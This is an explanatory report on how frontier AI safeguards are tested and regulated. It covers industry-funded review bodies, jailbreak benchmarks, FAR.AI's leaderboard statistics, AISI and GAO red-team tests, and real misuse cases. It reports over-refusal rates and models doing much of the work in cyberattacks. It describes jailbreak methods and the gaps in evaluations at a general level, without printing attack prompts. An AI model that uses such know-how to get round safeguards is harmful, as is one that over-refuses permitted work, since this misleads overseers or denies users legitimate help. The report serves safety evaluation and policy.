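Most of the detailed proposals come from companies that would have to follow them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that AI companies would fund it under government oversight, just as financial firms fund the body that polices Wall Street brokers. Independent experts would make up a majority of its board. Review would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of release. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

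Anthropic's own bill shows why critics worry about developers helping to write the rules. According to Baker Botts, the bill would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model and would override some state laws on risk disclosure and outside evaluation. Those limits would give developers predictable rules and would also spare Anthropic a repeat of its experience in June. Hatheway argued in May that any review loses its independence if the companies under review help design it, and the coalition that wrote to the Senate also wanted the government to set the standards.

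Developers employ most of the experts, so a government that shut them out completely would lose access to that expertise. It can instead ask for their advice in public, publish its drafts and explain why it accepted or rejected each suggestion. It can also exempt small companies from expensive duties. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

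Industry money is less of a problem if it passes through a common fund. The crucial change in Gujarat was that factories no longer chose their auditors or controlled the auditors' pay. Hassabis's proposed body could work the same way if it assigned testers itself. If developers could choose among approved testers, the testers would again have an incentive to please them.

### What testers can safely publish

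Publishing a full report on tests of a safeguard can help attackers by showing them which approaches failed and which nearly worked. Developers could also train a model to pass a published test without making it safer in other respects.

The administration has a further reason for secrecy. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the vetting scheme mainly gives the government a head start in understanding new models, which could help its own cyber operations and defences. The columnist concedes that a wholly secret process does not inspire confidence and notes that nobody uses secret tests to approve medicines or cars. If he is right about the purpose, the scheme cannot do what the third view requires, because a review that exists to inform intelligence agencies gives the public no grounds for trusting a developer's safeguards, however thorough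 it is.

Governments have long published rules while keeping the tests for them secret. For decades, the US government published the key lengths at which an encryption product needed an export licence but kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy proposes the same for AI. Officials could publish which abilities trigger a review and what counts as passing, but keep the test questions secret, as an examination board does.

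For jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let secrecy agreements cover the full prompts and the harmful answers, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They would also permit reports to governments and other affected developers. The public would learn that a universal jailbreak had existed, how serious it was and how long the developer took to fix it. These facts would give attackers little practical help, although even a general description can sometimes suggest where to look.

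### The proposed remedies and their status

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make several changes now, including publishing their grading criteria and accepting reports year-round. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

Their longer-term proposal is a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports. It would grade each report on a common scale and send it to every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to fix the problem before the finder could publish. The clearinghouse would pay finders with money from developers, and publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how quickly the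 developer fixed them. Officials could then compare developers without relying on what each one chose to report.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers do not have to respond to the reports. No organisation yet performs all the functions that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe.

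Permanent examiners could find problems that a clearinghouse would miss, such as a safeguard that a developer weakened during training or a flaw that its staff found and did not report. But inspectors who work closely with the people they inspect can become too friendly with them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, normally moves them to another site within seven years. The November framework has no such rule, and its examiners are still only a proposal.

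The leaders of the main US AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September 2026 that includes internal and external auditors. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

Compulsory checks would need a new federal law. The Frontier Act would create an under secretary of commerce who could license independent organisations to assess developers. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed letting the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test products and letting companies challenge a blocked release in court. On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell published a plan for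 independent audits before release, with guaranteed access for qualified testers. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, wants to stop companies from releasing new models until they prove that they have safeguards against the models' use in planning terrorist attacks, according to NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026). The proposal's effect would depend on who judged the proof and by what standard. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper has made third-party evaluation a priority, and that the Republican Ted Cruz hopes for bipartisan agreement on catastrophic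 risk. Any bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and in September he said that the government's existing powers were adequate.

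## What a clean test result proves

When an independent tester examines a model under published rules and reports everything, the best result the developer can hope for is that the tester found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic made this claim for Fable 5 at its launch, and FAR.AI, Adam Gleave's non-profit, reported the same in July 2026. How much this result proves depends on which attacks the testers tried, how long they tried and whether they would have recognised a success.

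### Four kinds of test

The simplest test is a fixed benchmark, which gives every model the same prompts. Scale AI's *Fortress* contains more than 1,010 prompts that experts wrote to draw out dangerous answers about weapons, political violence and crime. Each prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful answer would contain, and three AI models use them to judge each answer. A model's risk score is the average share of questions to which most judges answer yes.

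Each dangerous prompt also has a harmless partner on a similar topic. A model's over-refusal score is the share of these harmless prompts that it refuses. Among the older models that Scale AI lists with both scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, about 13 out of 100, but refused 21 per cent of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's o3 had a risk score of 16 and refused only 7 per cent.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured how much jailbreaks change a model's behaviour. They put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. Their Resilience Gap is the share of safe answers to the plain requests minus the share of safe answers to the rewritten ones. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

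A small gap doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a model that gave unsafe answers to 40 per cent of requests both with and without an attack would have a gap of zero. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have been robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues recommend reading these scores alongside a measure of usefulness, because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

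Fixed benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, but they test a model only on the prompts they contain. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) therefore varies the language (English or Korean) and the national setting of its 1,235 tasks to measure how each affects a model's safety. To stop developers from training models on the test, Scale AI keeps about half of its prompts private, and Maple and colleagues keep their attacks secret.

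Human attackers can try attacks that are not on a fixed list. Expert red-teamers adjust their approach as they learn how a safeguard responds. Bounties attract many more people, but their skill and effort are harder to know. In automated search, a program builds and runs thousands of attacks, so testers can test several models in the same way and estimate the cost of each successful attack.

| Kind of test | Usual measure | What a clean result covers | Main weakness |
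|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Share of harmful prompts answered | Those prompts, in that language | Developers can train on published prompts |
| Expert red-teaming | Hours to the first jailbreak | Those experts, in the time they had | Results depend heavily on skill and access |
| Bounty | Attempts, hours and successful reports | The people who took part | Skilled attackers may stay away |
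| Automated search | Successes per thousand attacks, or cost per success | Attacks that the program can build | New kinds of attack fall outside it |

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

The most detailed public comparison of leading models' safeguards, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), uses automated search. The team collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, including ways to frame a request, disguise its wording and follow up on an answer. Most were adapted from public sources. The building blocks form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team ran 1,000 random combinations against each model, plus 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer.

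The harmful requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks, with 72 requests in each field. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team narrowed the attacks down in three rounds:

1. Each attack faced 8 requests in each field and went forward in any field where it succeeded on at least half.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that field and again needed to succeed on at least half.
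3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests. Timm and colleagues called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
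| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | No finds; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | No finds; estimated above $14,000 |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist this kind of attack better than the other two models, and the differences are too large to be explained by luck. If Fable 5 had been as vulnerable as Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chance of finding nothing in 1,000 random attacks would have been less than one in 50 million.

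But the test does not separate the best models from one another. It also found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are older. The results are consistent with Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards yet deployed, but they don't show that its safeguards are stronger than those of the other models with clean scores. The result also applies only to the re-released Fable 5, not the version the government forced off the market, because FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had added its new classifier.

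Timm and colleagues used the same attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably produces practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Other developers already use defences that would close the gaps, so a failure shows that a developer could have done better with public methods. A pass is less informative, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety". A government could therefore use the standard to identify weak safeguards with some confidence, but it would need other evidence that a safeguard was strong.

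### What zero in a thousand leaves open

If a fraction *p* of possible attacks would work, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.3 per cent of attacks work. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. FAR.AI's chart uses the slightly more cautious Wilson method, which gives a limit of about 0.4 per cent.

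In a space of 100 million combinations, 0.3 per cent would be 300,000 working jailbreaks. This is the most the result allows, not an estimate, and the true number could be zero. Many would be near-copies of one another. But an attacker needs only one working jailbreak, and a thousand failed random attempts cannot rule out that one exists.

The team spread its random attacks evenly over 23 basic strategies, which left about 43 attacks for each. If 5 per cent of one strategy's variants worked, all 43 attacks using that strategy would still fail about 11 per cent of the time. A random sample this size can therefore rule out widespread weakness much more firmly than a weakness confined to one strategy.

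The attacker's skill also affects the success rate. Attacks chosen by the red-teamer worked 77 per cent of the time against Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3 per cent for random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46 and 1.8 per cent. A low success rate for random attacks is therefore a poor guide to what an expert could achieve. The same expert's 500 attacks all failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring, but one person chose the attacks and had not tailored them to either model.

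A tester can also miss a jailbreak that worked. FAR.AI used an AI model to grade the answers, then had its own staff check 600 of them. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes. If it missed successes at that rate for every jailbreak, one that worked on 90 per cent of requests would appear to work on only 69 per cent, and the team would not count it as universal.

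The problem was worst in biology, where the grader missed a third of the real successes. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked every time would appear to work on only 67 per cent of requests. FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models in the main comparison, including the two weak ones. The grader may be part of the reason, but it cannot be the whole reason, because the same method found ten for an older model, Grok 4.3.

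Timm and colleagues argue that these errors do not change the ranking of the models. They are probably right, given how large the differences are, but the same errors could more easily invalidate a claim that a model had no successful jailbreaks. The staff's check included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review they found no real jailbreaks among them. This suggests that successful jailbreaks of such models are rare, but it also means that nobody knows how well the grader would recognise one.

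### Putting a price on a jailbreak nobody found

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 by dividing what it spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. With no finds, this method would mean dividing by zero. An appendix to the report therefore models an attacker who tests one candidate after another until one works:

Expected cost = price per request × requests per candidate × candidates tried before a success

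To save money, the attacker first tries each candidate on 8 requests and runs the full 103-request test only on those that succeed on at least 4. The researchers also raise the estimate when the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, since they represent fewer separate weaknesses.

The number of candidates tried equals the size of the pool divided by the number of working attacks in it. When Timm and colleagues found none, they replaced the zero with 3.0, because a pool expected to contain three working attacks would still produce none 5 per cent of the time. In a pool of 1,000, that means one working attack per 333 candidates. Their lower bound of about $14,200 is the cost of trying 333 candidates at roughly $43 each.

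The $14,200 figure is strictly a lower bound on the average cost to an attacker, with 95 per cent confidence, though the researchers describe it as the least that an attacker would have to spend. If one candidate in 333 worked, about 63 per cent of attackers would succeed before spending $14,200, and half would succeed for less than about $9,800.

The bound also rises with the tester's effort. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 random attacks and none had worked, the same method would have given a bound of about $142,000, although the model would have been no harder to break. An official comparing bounds from two testers could easily conclude that one model has better safeguards when its tester only ran more attacks.

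Another weakness is that the published bound for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stays at $14,200 when the attacker screens candidates first, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's typical cost falls from about $3,300 to $393. By the appendix's formula, the bound should also fall, to about $1,100, because dropping a hopeless candidate after 8 requests costs about a thirteenth as much as giving it all 103. It is unclear why the published figure does not change. A bound of $1,100 would still exceed $581, the highest cost for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro under the same method, so the ranking would not change, but it would no longer support the headline claim that costs differ more than a hundredfold.

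The cost of jailbreaking the weaker models also depends on the method. FAR.AI's announcement lists a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at $24, which makes cyber that model's weakest field. The appendix lists it at $206, more than for any other field in which the team broke the model. These figures are more useful for ranking models than for estimating what a jailbreak would cost.

All of these estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so a real novice would probably pay more. They also leave out the risk that a developer notices thousands of dangerous requests and bans the account. Still, the lone novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case could spend up to $30,000, so a lower bound of $14,200 does not show that a safeguard would stop even that person.

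### Attacks outside the test

Every attack in the FAR.AI test was static, with its content fixed in advance. A dynamic attack uses each of the model's responses to improve the next attempt. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks because running one against every request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that dynamic attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the two models with clean scores.

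The team also tested the models only in conversation, without tools. Each attack was one message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups. Many serious cyberattacks would require a model to work as an agent over many steps, and a safeguard may then fail to detect a harmful purpose that it would detect in a direct question.

FAR.AI chose requests with little legitimate use, which makes the grading clearer. But the June dispute was about dual-use work, so a model could perform perfectly on FAR.AI's cyber requests and still have the weakness that Amazon reported.

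The 75 per cent threshold excludes other weaknesses. A technique that succeeded on 60 per cent of requests would be left out of the headline count, although an attacker could try again with different wording. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so some successes may be less dangerous than they look.

The team also did not measure how many harmless requests each model blocked. When it sent harmful requests to Fable 5 without any jailbreak, Anthropic's system blocked all of them before the model began to answer. OpenAI's system blocked most of the biology and cyber requests this way but few of the others, and GPT-5.6 Sol itself declined nearly everything that got through. Both models scored zero, though Fable 5 relied much more on filters, and the leaderboard doesn't show which of them blocked less legitimate work.

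### Anthropic's claims before the launch

Anthropic reported in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that an outside bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. In its statement of 12 June, the company said that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams had tested the safeguards "for thousands of hours in total". Two of these groups are independent of Anthropic, which makes the claim more credible, but the total combines hours from people with very different skills and levels of access.

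Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the launch, shows that the bounty had two parts. In the public part, participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Only the private part used Fable 5 itself. According to SC Media, participants in the public part made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks, each for one fairly simple task. The private part received 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks. Participants therefore seem to have spent most of the 1,000 hours cited in the launch post attacking Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.

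The figures also work out to one attempt every 36 seconds, which suggests many quick or automated tries rather than 1,000 hours of careful work. Even if every hour had been equally productive, by the rule of three a clean result would be consistent with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 333 hours of effort. At that rate, a hypothetical 10,000 people who each spent an hour attacking the released model could find 30.

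Two other tests of Fable 5 show how much the result depends on the choice of attack. An outside partner, whom Anthropic did not name, tried single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. UK AISI's experts developed their own jailbreak, and within a few hours it got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws.

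After about two more days, AISI had extended the jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model used tools. The jailbreak sometimes got the model through several malicious steps but could not reliably get it through a whole task. AISI was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic described this work in its launch post as "progress towards" a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak was true because of how Anthropic defined the term. Under the definition in its launch post, a universal jailbreak must let a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. Under FAR.AI's definition, it must succeed on three quarters of conversational requests in a single field. AISI's early jailbreak might have met FAR.AI's definition, but AISI gave no success rate, so outsiders can't check.

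Anthropic's claim to have improved on its earlier models depends partly on an internal test. An automated attacker tried to make each model complete a short cyber task over 400 turns, going back and starting again when a safeguard blocked it. This test was adaptive, unlike FAR.AI's. But Anthropic acknowledged that the tasks were mostly simple, sometimes no more than encrypting files on a remote computer. It had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic tasks. AISI warned against using its hours to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had needed to adapt its methods to longer tasks.

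The launch post does not give the number of requests the unnamed partner tried, and the statement of 12 June does not break down the thousands of hours by tester. Outside reviewers could examine the documents more easily than the tests behind them. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, assessed how transparent and verifiable the system card was, not how well the model performed.

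The system card also makes a more modest claim than the one in the launch post. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack" by leading experts. That prediction may be more useful to a government than a report that testers found nothing, because it specifies the kind of attacker and how long the attack lasts, and another team could prove it wrong.

By September Anthropic had changed its measure, reporting no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for the next version, Fable 5.1. Readers cannot tell from this claim and the earlier one whether the safeguards improved, because a jailbreak could unlock many harmless-looking requests without being severe, or one very dangerous task without being universal.

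### Evidence that would settle more

The most useful addition would be a long, adaptive attack on the exact version a developer plans to release. Before starting, the testers would set the number of expert hours and define what counts as success. They would then publish every partial success with the time it took, as Clymer and colleagues propose. Finding no universal jailbreak after 500 hours is stronger evidence of robustness if the experts had made no progress since the first day than if they were unlocking new tasks every week.

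Testers could also measure their own ability to find weaknesses if the developer mixed the real model with several versions that had deliberate gaps in their safeguards. Failure to break the real version would be strong evidence that its safeguards are robust if the testers found nine in ten of the deliberate gaps, but weak evidence if they found only two. FAR.AI's successes against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro partly serve this purpose. They show that its tools can defeat safeguards on a current model, but not that the tools could detect a gap in a defence like Fable 5's.

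Comparing the narrow jailbreaks that two independent teams find could help estimate how many remain. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose each team finds 20 jailbreaks. If 16 appear on both lists, the total is probably around 25 (20 × 20 ÷ 16), and the teams have found nearly all of them. If only 2 appear on both, the estimate is 200. The method underestimates the total when the teams think alike, but officials would still learn more from it than from either list alone.

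Better grading would take less work. Human reviewers could check the attacks that narrowly missed the threshold, and testers could report how many attacks succeeded on 25, 50 and 75 per cent of requests. Testers could also add harmless requests from the same fields, as Scale AI does, so that a developer could not earn a clean score just by blocking a whole subject.

Developers often change their classifiers after release, so each result should also include the test date and the version tested. A government deciding whether to suspend a model needs to know how the model's current safeguards perform against the attack in question. If the last test predates a major update, officials could ask the same testers to repeat the relevant part, which would take much less time than a full evaluation.

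## What safeguards have failed to stop

FAR.AI and UK AISI got very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks of each other. FAR.AI's result was clean, but AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July. AISI often developed them within hours. Some kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools, such as finding software flaws and writing exploits. Evidence from 2026 suggests that stronger models lose little of their ability when jailbroken.

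Both results can be right. FAR.AI used static attacks, while AISI could adapt its own. OpenAI also let AISI read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policies, and immediately showed it how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. FAR.AI tested the model a few days after launch, after OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported.

A criminal with an ordinary account learns only that a request failed, and may lose the account for trying. The hours AISI spent therefore probably understate the time such a person would need. OpenAI's system card does not estimate the difference, which AISI could measure by giving a second team the same task and an ordinary account. Criminals have advantages too, because there are many of them and they have no deadline.

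### What testers have broken

In 2024 AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested five language models and found all of them "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks", according to Holyrood's *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to dangerous prompts, UK Government finds*. Since then developers have added classifiers and given the institute much more access. CyberScoop reports that between May and August 2025 OpenAI gave AISI prototype safeguards, models without guardrails and internal monitoring tools to test GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a web browser. AISI found seven universal jailbreaks in ChatGPT agent over four rounds of testing.

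| System | Field | What AISI's testers achieved | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system | Biology | Broke the safeguards | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed system released six months later | Biology | Broke the safeguards | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | A universal jailbreak | 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cyber | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer tasks | A few hours, then about two more days |
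| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber | Universal jailbreaks in every round | Often within hours |

A jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had provided for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) from checking the fix, according to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

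Expert teams with privileged access have made progress against every system in the table, usually within a working day. These times can't be used to rank the models, because the fields, the testers' access and the length of the tasks differed.

OpenAI's cyber safeguards may keep failing because its monitoring system misses more dangerous cyber cases than biology ones. OpenAI reports that, on a deliberately difficult set of examples, the system caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous biology cases but only 80.6 per cent of the cyber ones, though the model itself may still refuse some of what the monitor misses. The company also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing time on one high-end chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the safeguards switched on, the best attack it found initially solved 10 per cent of the tasks on a hacking benchmark, and none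 after OpenAI made changes. Four private red-teaming organisations tested the model for over a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. AISI still expects further testing to produce jailbreaks like the ones it reported.

Results for chemical and biological weapons look better, but repeated attempts matter there too. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that gives the chance of breaking a model's safeguards in a single attempt. The first two columns of figures below come from the tracker. The last is a calculation that unrealistically assumes each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before.

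| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Attempts for an even chance of a biological break |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | About 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | About 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | About 11 |

Attackers might need fewer attempts if they learn from each failure, and might never succeed if they keep repeating a hopeless approach. Gray Swan found that these safeguards weakened under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's summary of a TechCrunch report. A break in this benchmark need not be universal, so the figures do not contradict FAR.AI's finding that some models had no universal jailbreaks. The figures suggest that a developer should worry more about an account's 20th suspicious request than its first.

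Gray Swan also ran a public contest in November 2026, in which 4,508 people made about 5.7 million attempts and 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants broke a safeguard, but they averaged more than 130 successful attempts each. Some of them may have tried more often than the others. Even so, a safeguard that stops about three quarters of attackers may do little against the rest.

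Gray Swan sells services to some of the developers it rates. It named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its users when it announced a $40 million investment in May (Gray Swan, 2026). It says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was still the easiest model to break in the November contest, with 11.4 per cent of attempts against it succeeding.

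Researchers at Cisco, which sells network security products, got past the biological safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* gives success rates of up to 88 per cent. These are far above Gray Swan's figures, probably because the two groups tested different model versions and counted different answers as dangerous.

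### The Government Accountability Office's undercover test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested whether someone posing as an ordinary user could obtain a workable attack plan. Its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, is dated 16 October 2026 and became public on 18 November. The investigators used consumer models available that spring, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Fable 5 did not yet exist, so the test does not show whether that model's safeguards were as good as Anthropic claimed in June.

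*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how GAO tested four AI platforms, which it chose using survey and web traffic data. GAO randomly assigned two to a scenario involving a mass-casualty explosive device and two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators posed as people who knew little about AI. They planned to end each test when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. Their prepared prompts failed on all four platforms, so they improvised. Every platform gave them potentially feasible information in less than 12 hours.

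GAO investigators then checked the answers by consulting a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, looking for the suggested materials in shops and visiting some of the suggested places. They built nothing and did not test every step. They called a plan "viable" if a person would probably be able to carry it out, which is a lower standard than a successful attack. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, as saying the results showed that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies".

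The plans contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date when nothing was happening at the target. Walsh told Cybernews (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*) that the two explosives plans contained no hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes invent. One of those plans included the wrong date, so he may have meant only the technical instructions.

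The safeguards on all four platforms reacted at some point by refusing, removing content or suspending an account, though one company suspended the investigators' account only after the test had ended. OpenAI later reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's answers and judged that three fell short of its current policy. By that count, more than 99 per cent of the answers were acceptable, but GAO still obtained information it considered viable for an attack. Brinsa uses this result to distinguish whether a control operated from what the user obtained, a distinction that a regulator looking only at refusal rates would miss.

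The companies raised several objections, and GAO accepted some of them. It agreed with Anthropic that four tests were too few for statistical significance or for comparing platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together, and OpenAI complained that GAO did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators'. This matters because a GAO investigator with access to experts may be better at spotting a bad answer than the novice the investigators were pretending to be.

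Anthropic's most important objection was that GAO had not shown that the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO conceded a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring such an advantage was outside the scope of its investigation. Nobody therefore knows how much of the information was available elsewhere, or how long the investigators would have needed to find it without a chatbot. Officials had lacked the same kind of evidence about Amazon's finding in June. The GAO test shows that four widely used products failed to withhold dangerous help, but not how much more dangerous that help made the person asking.

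All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the spring. OpenAI reran the requests that had produced the 325 answers on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, but GAO did not verify this. Repeating old requests favours the newer model, because a real attacker would adapt to its refusals. Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO had good reason to withhold the prompts from the public, but developers need to know what the weaknesses are to fix them.

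### Misuse by real attackers

The best-documented harm that safeguards have failed to stop so far is cybercrime. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some of more than $500,000. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. In both cases the model did much of the work before Anthropic banned the accounts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks.

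The evidence about terrorism is more alarming, but the results are less clear. In July 2026 University of Cambridge researchers described how Boko Haram, the Islamist insurgent group in Nigeria, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek. Its members used them for combat operations and designing explosive devices as well as for propaganda, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the group reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking, and that some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Neither account gives a number of attacks or deaths that would not have happened without AI. Boko Haram was making bombs long before chatbots existed, so its use of chatbots doesn't by itself show that they made the group deadlier.

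In biology, the known cases are mostly attempts, and many have an innocent explanation. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes five cases. In one, from May, someone affiliated with a military research institute asked Claude to draft a grant application for work to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. A classifier flagged the request and Claude refused, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that people rarely ask outright for help with a bioweapon and instead ask for specialised help with research that could serve peaceful or weapons purposes.

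Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity it linked to institutions of adversarial states. It found roughly 35 research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science", in a passage quoted by The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026). The company said its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it could not give the same assurance about its current models. This admission is more believable because it goes against Anthropic's commercial interest.

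Hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. Experts who later read some of the conversations judged part of ChatGPT's information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in such exchanges. The article does not link any of them to an attack, and some users may have been curious or writing fiction.

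Developers' threat reports are useful but one-sided evidence. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in its September report, but a company can only report the operations it has detected. As with counts of jailbreaks, a developer that monitors less can look safer because it finds fewer cases. To interpret the number of cases, officials would need to know how much misuse each company misses. Testers could estimate this by running harmless imitation campaigns without warning the monitoring team and counting how many it catches.

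### Attackers who go elsewhere

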